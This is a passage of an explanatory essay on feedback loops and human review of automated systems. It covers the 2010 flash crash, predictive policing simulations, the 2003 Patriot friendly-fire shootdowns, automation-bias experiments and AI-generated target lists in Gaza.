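The same company had placed an order of similar size within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with several programs that factored in price and time as well as volume, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the single program sold that many in about 20 minutes.

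### Why the same rule can be safe one day and not the next

A simple model shows how much depends on the other traders. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Let *B* be the number of contracts the market would trade each minute without the program. Each contract the program sells sets off *m* contracts of trading, counting the sale itself. Then:

volume next minute = *B* + *m* × 0.09 × volume now

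The loop gain is 0.09 × *m*. If *m* is 5, the gain is 0.45 and volume settles at *B* ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 1.82*B*. If *m* is 12, the gain is 1.08 and volume grows without limit. For a market that normally trades 10,000 contracts a minute, the two cases develop as follows.

| Minutes after the program starts | Volume per minute, *m* = 5 | Volume per minute, *m* = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
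| 1 | 14,500 | 20,800 |
| 2 | 16,500 | 32,500 |
| 5 | 18,000 | 73,400 |
| 10 | 18,200 | 166,500 |

If nobody reacts to the sales, *m* is 1 and the program takes about 76 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. It takes about 47 minutes when *m* is 5 and 11 minutes when *m* is 12. In the model, the growth stops only when the program has nothing left to sell. A real market has other limits, such as traders who withdraw or an exchange that halts trading.

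The value of *m* depends on how many buyers there are and how nervous everyone is, not on anything in the program's code. A company that tested the program on a calm day, when *m* was 5, would have seen trading pick up a little and then level off. It would have had no reason to worry unless it asked what would happen when buyers were scarce. In the terms of the British defence directive, the program had left its operational design domain, and it measured nothing that could have revealed this.

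The gain also depends on the target percentage. With *m* at 12, a target of 5% instead of 9% would lower the gain to 0.6. HackerNoon's *How trading algorithms can trigger flash crashes* describes a simulation whose results are consistent with this. Researchers calibrated a model of the market and varied only the selling program's target percentage. Small percentages produced limited crashes, and within a certain range larger ones produced deeper crashes.

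An engineer could instead subtract the program's own sales from the volume it measures, but this would help little. With *m* at 12, one of the 12 contracts is the program's own sale and the other 11 are trades that followed from it. Subtracting that sale lowers the gain from 1.08 to 0.99, and volume would still be about ten times normal after ten minutes. The British definition of an open loop has the same weakness, since a system can meet it even when its input is mostly other people's reactions to its own output.

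A limit on price would have worked better because price helps show whether buyers are absorbing the sales, which volume alone does not. If volume triples and the price holds, they are, but if the price drops 3%, they probably are not. The exchange's safeguard relied on price, so it was something like an independent check on the program's assumption that high volume meant willing buyers. It was not fully independent because the program's sales also affected the price, but they pushed it down, which was a sign of trouble.

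### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' account has critics. CME Group insists that its markets "functioned properly" that day. By its figures, the fund company's order made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million main E-mini contracts traded on 6 May. That share, which seems too small to crash a market, leaves out an unknown number of other trades that the order provoked. Euromoney's *Securities trading* also reported that the official findings had not convinced everyone in the business. Commentators have variously blamed a swing in the dollar against the yen, a large purchase of options by a hedge fund, and firms that flooded exchanges with orders to slow down their competitors.

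In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, to make other traders think prices were about to fall. According to Markets Media, his orders averaged 504 contracts, compared with seven for other traders, and allegedly drew others into the market. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing deceptive orders, but his plea doesn't establish how much of the crash he caused.

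These explanations are mostly compatible. Sarao's orders, the yen or the hedge fund could each have increased the number of sellers or made buyers more cautious, and in the model either change raises *m*. The critics' strongest argument is that a single order doesn't explain everything. They have not shown that the loop was absent, because the 9% rule is documented and the program counted the trading it provoked. How much the loop added to the fall remains uncertain.

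### Crime records that depend on patrols

Prices quickly gave traders a rough indication that something was wrong, but policing can lack an equivalent signal. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and police forces use the forecasts to decide where to patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) distinguish between records of incidents that residents report and records of incidents that officers discover on patrol. Officers discover incidents only where they are sent, so if the software chose those places, its forecasts helped select its next data.

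PredPol, a program that the Los Angeles police and other American forces have used, treats crimes rather like earthquakes, which tend to produce aftershocks nearby. It forecasts the rate of crime in a district as

forecast rate = *μ* + the sum of *θωe*^(−*ωt*) over past incidents

where *μ* is the district's background rate and *t* is the time since each incident. An incident raises the forecast by *θω* at first, and the increase fades at a speed set by *ω*. The formula makes no distinction between an incident that a resident reported and one that an officer came across. A patrol that finds drugs on a street corner therefore raises the forecast for that corner, which makes another patrol there more likely. As Ensign and colleagues put it, PredPol predicts where people will record incidents, which is not the same as where crime will happen.

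In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published method on drug crime records from Oakland, California, and compared the results with an estimate of where drug use took place. They made the estimate by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated list of residents that matches the census. Estimated drug use was spread across much of the city, but police records were concentrated in a few districts. The software would have directed patrols at Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs about equally.

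Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime by 20% wherever the software sent them, and fed the additional records back into the software. Its forecasts moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use, and it kept sending patrols to the same places.

One objection was that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum, who worked for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), replied in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. The distinction matters little for drug crime, since neither the buyer nor the seller is likely to call the police, and many reports begin with something an officer saw.

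A more serious limitation is that the study is a simulation, and the 20% increase is an assumption. Lum's summary, HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), presents it as a demonstration of how such software "may amplify" existing bias. The simulation shows that this mechanism works on real records, but it cannot show how strong the effect would have been on Oakland's streets.

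### Sixty records against forty

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and any patrol in either district has a 10% chance of finding an incident. By historical accident, the police have 60 past records from the first district and 40 from the second. They have 100 patrols to assign each day.

If patrols follow the records, 60 go to the first district and find 6 incidents, while 40 go to the second and find 4. The totals are now 66 and 44, so the first district still has 60% of the records, and the same thing happens the next day. The loop gain is exactly 1, because the original error neither grows nor shrinks. The forecast would also look accurate if tested against new records, because the software predicted that 60% of incidents would come from the first district and 6 out of 10 did.

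Suppose the police send all 100 patrols to the district with the most records. They find 10 incidents there and none in the second district, because no one is patrolling it. The totals become 70 and 40, and the first district's share rises to 63.6%. After ten such days it is 80%. The software predicts a growing difference in crime between the districts, although there is none.

Dividing the number of incidents by the number of patrols removes the illusion. Six incidents from 60 patrols is 10%, and so is four from 40. But this check requires some patrols in both districts. If all 100 go to the first, the police can calculate a rate of 10% there but have no data to calculate one for the second. Sending a few patrols to places the software doesn't recommend has a short-term drawback, but it's the only way to find out by patrolling whether the recommendation was right.

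### What the urn model proves

Ensign and colleagues analysed this process with an urn model, a standard device in probability theory. The urn contains red balls for records from one district and black balls for records from the other. Each day someone draws a ball at random, and its colour determines which district the officer visits. The ball then goes back into the urn, along with a new one of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

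When crime is equal in both districts, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls, not on the true crime rate. With 60 red and 40 black balls at the start, the final share averages 60% and usually lies between 50% and 70%. With 6 and 4, the average is the same, but the share usually lies between about 30% and 86%. The constant 60% in the patrol example is therefore an average. In a single city, luck in the first weeks can reduce or increase the imbalance, and the process then preserves the result.

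When crime rates differ, the outcome is more extreme. If the rates are *λ*A and *λ*B, and *x* is the first district's current share of the records, then the probability that the next record comes from the first district is

*xλ*A ÷ (*xλ*A + (1 − *x*)*λ*B)

Suppose the crime rate is 10% in the first district and 11% in the second, and both start with the same number of records. The next record comes from the first district with probability 47.6%, so its share of the records tends to slip below half. Fewer patrols then go there, fewer records come back, and its share slips further. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the second district gets every patrol. They consider an allocation fair if each district's share of the police matches its share of the crime, which would give the second district about 52%.

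The theorem correctly describes the long run, but with crime rates as similar as these, no police force would ever reach it. Suppose the first district starts with 60 records to the second's 40 and has the lower crime rate. On average, the second district would catch up only once each had about 3,500 records, which would take 100 daily patrols nearly two years. To reach 90% of the records, it would need more than a hundred trillion of them. A larger difference in crime rates speeds up the process, as does discarding old records, which gives each new incident more weight.

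Ensign and colleagues tested their urn model of predictive policing on data from Oakland. They used the two areas of the city with the most recorded incidents, 609 and 379, and a randomly chosen area with only 7. From Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use, they assumed that 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day occurred in these areas. To imitate software that learns only from recent data, they gave every ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. They ran the process 1,000 times, for 1,000 simulated days each. The busiest area should have received 56.7% of the police when paired with the second busiest, and 61.0% when paired with the random area. In both pairings, the model moved towards sending all the police to the busiest area.

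### Two remedies and their limits

Reports from residents offer some protection because they come in whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues repeated the test with reported and discovered incidents weighted equally. They emphasise that the model still settled on the wrong answer, but their formula implies that the error becomes quite small. Without residents' reports, the busiest area would get 100% of the police. Including them would reduce its share to about 60% where it should get 56.7%, and to about 66% where it should get 61.0%.

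This means an independent check can remove most of the damage without replacing the system's own data. But the result depends on the assumption that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. If people in one district have stopped calling the police because nobody comes, the low number of reports from that district is misleading too.

The second remedy corrects the data on discovered incidents. If police go to a district 90% of the time, nine out of ten discoveries will come from there even when crime is equal. Ensign and colleagues therefore randomly discard 90% of that district's discoveries and 10% of the other's. In the example with 100 patrols, the police would keep each of the first district's 6 discoveries with a 40% chance and each of the second's 4 with a 60% chance, adding an average of 2.4 new records from each district. The inherited lead of 60 to 40 then shrinks proportionally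 as equal numbers of new records accumulate.

This filter works on the data before the software receives them, so a police force could use it without access to the software's code. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol itself, which they retrained every simulated day on the previous 180 days of incidents. They ran each year-long simulation 300 times. Without the filter, the forecasts varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the right ratio. When the filter was added, they fluctuated around that ratio but were still quite noisy.

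Neither this correction nor dividing by patrols can remove a bias in what officers record. Suppose crime is equal in two districts, but officers in the first write up every minor offence while those in the second let half of them go. The first district will show twice as many recorded offences per patrol, and even a perfectly corrected system will send it two-thirds of the police. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may fail once discovered and reported incidents stop tracking real crime. A force can correct for where officers went because it knows where it sent them, but it needs evidence from somebody else to correct for what they ignored. Similarly, an army cannot check a list of targets by counting how many names the same software produced.

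### The Los Angeles field trial

Simulations can exaggerate a loop by leaving out what dampens it in practice, so field evidence matters. In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, researchers randomly alternated between patrol areas chosen by the aftershock method and areas chosen by human crime analysts. Officers did not know which method had produced their maps. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews such studies, reports that the algorithm's patrols reduced crime (burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles) by an average of 7.4% for every thousand minutes of patrol time, compared with the analysts' patrols.

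*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* used arrest data from the same experiments to look for racial bias. The proportion of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two methods. The places the algorithm picked had more arrests but also more crime, and arrests adjusted for that difference were lower or unchanged. The lead researcher was the anthropologist P. Jeffrey Brantingham, whose team's work is the basis of PredPol, according to the American Mathematical Society. That connection is a reason to want replication by others, but the random assignment still makes this better evidence about actual arrests than either Oakland simulation.

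The trial tested whether the algorithm added bias to the choices analysts were already making. If the analysts relied on the same skewed records, both methods could have been equally biased, and the comparison would have shown no difference. The trial was also not well suited to detecting a slow loop. Incidents from both kinds of patrol presumably went into the same police database, so any effect of one day's patrols on later records would have reached both methods.

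The risk of a runaway loop also depends on which crimes the software forecasts. People whose cars have been stolen usually tell the police, if only for the insurance, so the software gets evidence that does not depend on patrols. Lum and Isaac studied drug crime, where most of the evidence comes from officers, so the two sets of results are less contradictory than they first appear. Forecasting burglary from victims' reports may be fairly safe, but the same software could enter a runaway loop if a police force gave it data on drug offences.

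### The European Union's rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act mentions feedback loops by name. It places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. This deals with the problem more directly than anything in the British directive.

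*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains why such a rule belongs with robustness requirements. A feedback loop can cause a distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use no longer resemble its training data. Engineers normally associate such shifts with outside causes, such as a hospital buying a new X-ray machine, but in a feedback loop the model itself causes the shift. A test before release may therefore miss the problem, because the model's outputs have not yet affected anything.

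The rule covers only systems that keep learning, which is a considerable limitation because a loop can form without learning. Software that retrains every day on new crime records, as PredPol did in the simulations, would probably be covered. The selling program of 2010, however, followed the same fixed instructions throughout, and only its input changed. For high-risk systems that do not learn, developers would have to rely on the article's more general requirement of resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems.

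Crime forecasts for a whole district might also fall outside the Act's high-risk category, because the law enforcement uses listed there mostly concern individual people, such as assessing how likely someone is to offend.

None of this applies yet. According to the National Law Review, the rules for the listed high-risk uses were to take effect on 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, including police forces, have until 2 August 2030 to comply. In that time, patrols will add four more years of records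 to this slow loop.

The July amendment could help organisations detect such loops. It allows those that use AI to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A police force could use this permission to check whether its software was concentrating patrols on one ethnic group, though the amendment states that it creates no obligation to do so.

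The Act does not cover military systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates it. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, part of the Act's preamble, gives as reasons that member states are responsible for their own national security and that public international law already governs defence. The exclusion depends on how the software is used, so if an army used a police force's forecasting program, unmodified, only to plan patrols in an occupied city, the rule on feedback loops would not apply.

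## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns and experiments on people who approve machine advice

An exchange can interrupt a runaway loop by halting trading, and a police force can compare its forecasts with residents' reports. Armed forces usually rely on a person to look at a system's output and decide whether to act on it, which works only if the person can recognise a wrong output. The Patriot air defence system provides an unusually well-documented test of this. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries operated by trained soldiers shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

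A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where a small crew watches screens. The radar tracks objects in the air, and a computer classifies each one, largely from the way it flies. In automatic mode, the battery then fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces this mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the mode suited Safeguard. But Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are more likely.

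### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry into what happened to the second aircraft.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft normally answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Neither man in the Tornado had time to eject.

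The crew had very little to compare the symbol with:

| Possible evidence | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF reply | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure |
| Unencrypted IFF reply | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Headquarters' picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
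| The aircraft's later flight path | The crew fired before it changed |

The missing IFF reply misled the crew twice. The computer had already used it as one of the characteristics that identified the target as a hostile missile. When the crew sent their own query and got no reply, they took the silence as further evidence for that classification, though it was mostly the same evidence again.

The board concluded that if the crew had waited, new radar measurements of the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. The computer's criteria were also generic, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known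 to have.

The board lists "autonomous" operation of the battery among its eight contributory factors. Here the word means that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the weapon acted without its crew. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the Tornado's faulty equipment and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The Tornado's crew could not have known about the fault, because certain power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. They believed their IFF was working, so they had no reason to follow the procedure for flying home without it.

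### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In principle, this put a person back in control of firing.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also thought it had detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Because each report made the others more convincing, the operators became "increasingly confident" that they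 were all tracking the same missile.

The officer directing the battle from the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure. The safeguard depended on a deliberate human decision to fire, and in Hawley's account nobody made one. Central Command, however, says the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

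The accounts also differ on what the radar had detected. Central Command found that operators mistook the jet for a missile, while Hawley says electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. In his account, the interceptor flew towards that track, switched on its own seeker and found White's aircraft instead.

This disagreement affects which checks could have caught the error. Riggs (2004) reports in *Blue On Blue*, a television investigation based largely on unnamed Army sources, that the operators could have opened a tab showing the target's speed, but that the missiles launched before anyone did. If the radar was following the jet, the speed would have shown that the target was not a missile. If the track was a phantom, its computed speed might also have looked like a missile's, and only another sensor could have exposed the error.

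The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each battery mistakes one in 1,000 passing aircraft for a missile. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same aircraft only once in a million. If the same interference or software fault causes all their mistakes, both will be wrong about the same one in 1,000, and the second report adds no evidence. The real rate of shared mistakes was probably between these two, but the operators had no way to tell what it was.

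Riggs's sources also describe crews who did not act on the system's output. The crew of a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the second F/A-18 reclassified as a missile on their screen. They had more time, so their officers examined the flight data and held fire despite orders to launch. The next day, the battery involved in White's death showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, but its commanders no longer trusted the display and did not shoot. These accounts are hard to verify because the battalion's data recorders were not working. If they are accurate, much the same soldiers with the same equipment could act as a real check on the system once they had time and a reason to doubt it.

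### What changed afterwards

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's record in the war and found that the encrypted IFF system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Sensors did not share data, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board also thought Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews who trusted the software, was designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to this war. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

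At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier raises many false alarms. One that mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false alarms over 41,000 sorties, alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. In the war itself, two of the 11 targets that Patriot crews engaged were friendly aircraft. A crew taught that the system is almost never wrong can easily confuse the tiny chance that a friendly aircraft triggers an alarm with the much larger chance that an alarm is false.

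The Defense Science Board recommended repairing IFF, connecting the sensors and giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted protected corridors for returning aircraft. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry added a live IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out the British recommendations by May 2004.

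The most drastic change came during the war, when the US Air Force responded to White's death by barring Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This involved someone with a wider view of the airspace, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission. Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more Iraqi missiles came.

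The Army later added oversight to the chain of command and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley welcomed this but wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that soldiers still left the job before mastering it. The same kinds of mistakes recurred in tests of new software, particularly when a test departed from its script. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The American directive on autonomy in weapons also sets rules for testing and training.

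Training may not be enough, though, because watching a machine that is nearly always right is hard. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can stay alert for that long and then rebuild a picture of the airspace in a minute. When an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre, he objected that the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

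Such mistakes still happen. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, though nobody died (Defense-Aerospace, *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, 2025). According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that an American aircraft brought down an F-16 that December. Automation may have had little to do with some of these losses.

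### A survey of 9,000 civilians

Accident inquiries start from cases where people failed, so they cannot show how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tried to measure this with a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain.

Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by a few features, and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten more aircraft with some features hidden, and had either seven or ten seconds to answer. After most answers, they received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. When they received no advice, their first answer stood. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing,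 and they made the advice right or wrong at random.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, a score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. Those with the lowest scores switched about 20% of the time, those with moderate scores 25%, and those with the highest scores 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. People switched about three percentage points more often when a round was harder, and less than two points more often when the AI was described as well tested.

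This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears. The main measure combines switches to wrong advice, which are mistakes, with switches to right advice, which are improvements. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser. The fall to 16% is uncertain too, because it comes from a curve fitted to data with few people at the top end. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

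Horowitz and Kahn defend using civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. But the participants had no military training, no commander waiting for an answer and no lives at stake. A later experiment tested how much military training matters.

### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main comparison covered only AI advice given in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

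Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%. The advice was wrong in only about half of the rounds, so when it was wrong, people switched to it about twice as often. Kahn and colleagues estimate this rate at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the description made little difference to the young civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. Such trust is sensible in general, but it makes a good system's rare errors harder to catch. They cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with ones whose accuracy varied.

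The experiment also measured too little reliance on the machine. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust. This is doubtful because they counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520 rounds. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

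The difference between cadets and civilians in accepting wrong advice is more convincing, although its cause is unclear. Cadets were much better at the task from the start, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, but the difference remained after adjusting for this. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military and AI education helped, but do not claim to have proved it. The civilians had taken the test three years earlier, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a tiny amount of course credit. The result still undermines the assumption that civilians can stand in for soldiers, at least for this task.

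Both experiments gave people advantages that the Patriot crews lacked. Participants saw the aircraft and had to commit to an answer before they heard the machine's. The Patriot crews had no picture of the aircraft and saw the computer's classification first, as a symbol on a screen. The 8% error rate is therefore closer to what a reviewer can achieve in good conditions than to what a commander should expect in battle.

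### When approval is a check

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, ranks human control of weapons in five levels. At the third, the machine chooses a target and a person must approve it. He calls this level unacceptable in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, citing an experiment by Mary Cummings with software for directing Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators working at this level became significantly less accurate.

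Sharkey is right that approval alone guarantees little, but the cadets also did little more than approve or reject advice, and they resisted most of the wrong advice. The information they could compare it with probably matters more than the level of control. For example, suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. One reviewer sees only the software's display and catches 20% of the errors. Another has an independent source, such as video from a different sensor, and catches 80%. Neither rejects any correct recommendations. A third is wary and rejects a random fifth of all recommendations.

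| | Display only | Independent source | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations approved | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 8.2% | 2.2% | 10% |

The random reviewer catches as many errors as the one with the display but doesn't improve the approved recommendations, a tenth of which are still wrong. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't prove that the review was careful. An auditor would have to check whether the rejected recommendations were wrong more often than the approved ones, which again requires evidence from outside the system.

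The gap widens when approved outputs return as inputs. In the earlier example of a database of suspects, ten innocent people led the software to flag others like them, with a loop gain of 1.2. A reviewer who catches 20% of the new errors lowers the gain to 0.96, and the total levels off at 250 innocent people. A reviewer who catches 80% lowers it to 0.24, and the total levels off at about 13. If tiredness reduces the first reviewer's catch rate from 20% to 15%, the gain rises to 1.02 and the errors grow without limit.

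A system with the first kind of reviewer could still count as open loop under the British directive's footnote. In practice the loop is closed, because the reviewer's decision depends almost entirely on the system's output. The approval may also do harm, because a later analyst who sees an officer's name beside a record will probably take the name as independent confirmation.

An independent source helps only if the reviewer can use it. The southern Patriot battery had time to examine its flight data, and its officers were willing to disobey an order to launch. Reviewers with only seconds for each name, as some reports alleged of targeting in Gaza, could hardly use one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on automation bias, which found that the most effective designs make people verify the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding make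 misplaced trust more likely. An explanation also comes from the same system, so reading it may help a reviewer understand an error without making them any more likely to notice it.

### When the machine is right and the person is wrong

People make mistakes that machines could prevent. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) cites the shootdown as an accident that flawed software development and procurement helped cause. Both accounts could be true, since a computer can hold the right information but present it in a way that a frightened crew misreads.

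Patriot itself provides better evidence for automation. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or loss of life. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a large salvo, because operators who managed each interception themselves could be overwhelmed. People can die if a reviewer rejects correct recommendations during such an attack.

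The case for letting the machine act is strong when missiles are arriving and little else is in the sky. It was much weaker in Iraq, where friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles, and it hardly applies to a list of suspects that an analyst could check over several days.

Other sensors also provided an independent check on Patriot's success record. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine interceptions as successes because enough of these sensors had observed them, and judged the ninth only probable. The screens in the control stations would have been unreliable evidence. According to Riggs, after the launch that killed White, they showed that a ballistic missile had been destroyed, and the crews were euphoric.

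## AI-generated target lists in Gaza

After Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240 on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used software in Gaza to list thousands of people as possible targets. Israeli intelligence officers have described spending 20 seconds on each name, though they were not responding to an incoming missile. A Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to judge a single alarm while a missile seemed to be approaching.

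Most public knowledge of these lists comes from *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. The military denies much of what they told him. Other outlets have often repeated the officers' figures, but usually from the same interviews, so the repetition adds little evidence.

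### Scores for people, recommendations for buildings

Lavender flags people, and another program, the Gospel, flags buildings. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, developed Lavender, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database.

Abraham's sources said that Lavender analyzes data from mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on information about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group. The program learned which characteristics those people shared, looked for them in everyone else, and gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, writing under a pen name, listed suspicious characteristics such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months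 and moving house often. He did not mention Lavender, so his examples are only clues to how it works.

Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. Four of the six sources said Lavender had at one stage flagged as many as 37,000 people as suspects. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the total changed all the time because it depended on "where you set the bar".

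Less is public about the Gospel than about Lavender. Ynetnews, summarising a Washington Post investigation, describes hundreds of predictive algorithms that process a store of intelligence known as "the pool" and produce recommendations. It is unclear how the Gospel scores a building or how long anyone spends reviewing the result, so the officers' figures for errors and checking times apply only to Lavender.

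At least two other programs helped turn Lavender's names into strikes. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) argues that criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, so it helps to distinguish between the programs.

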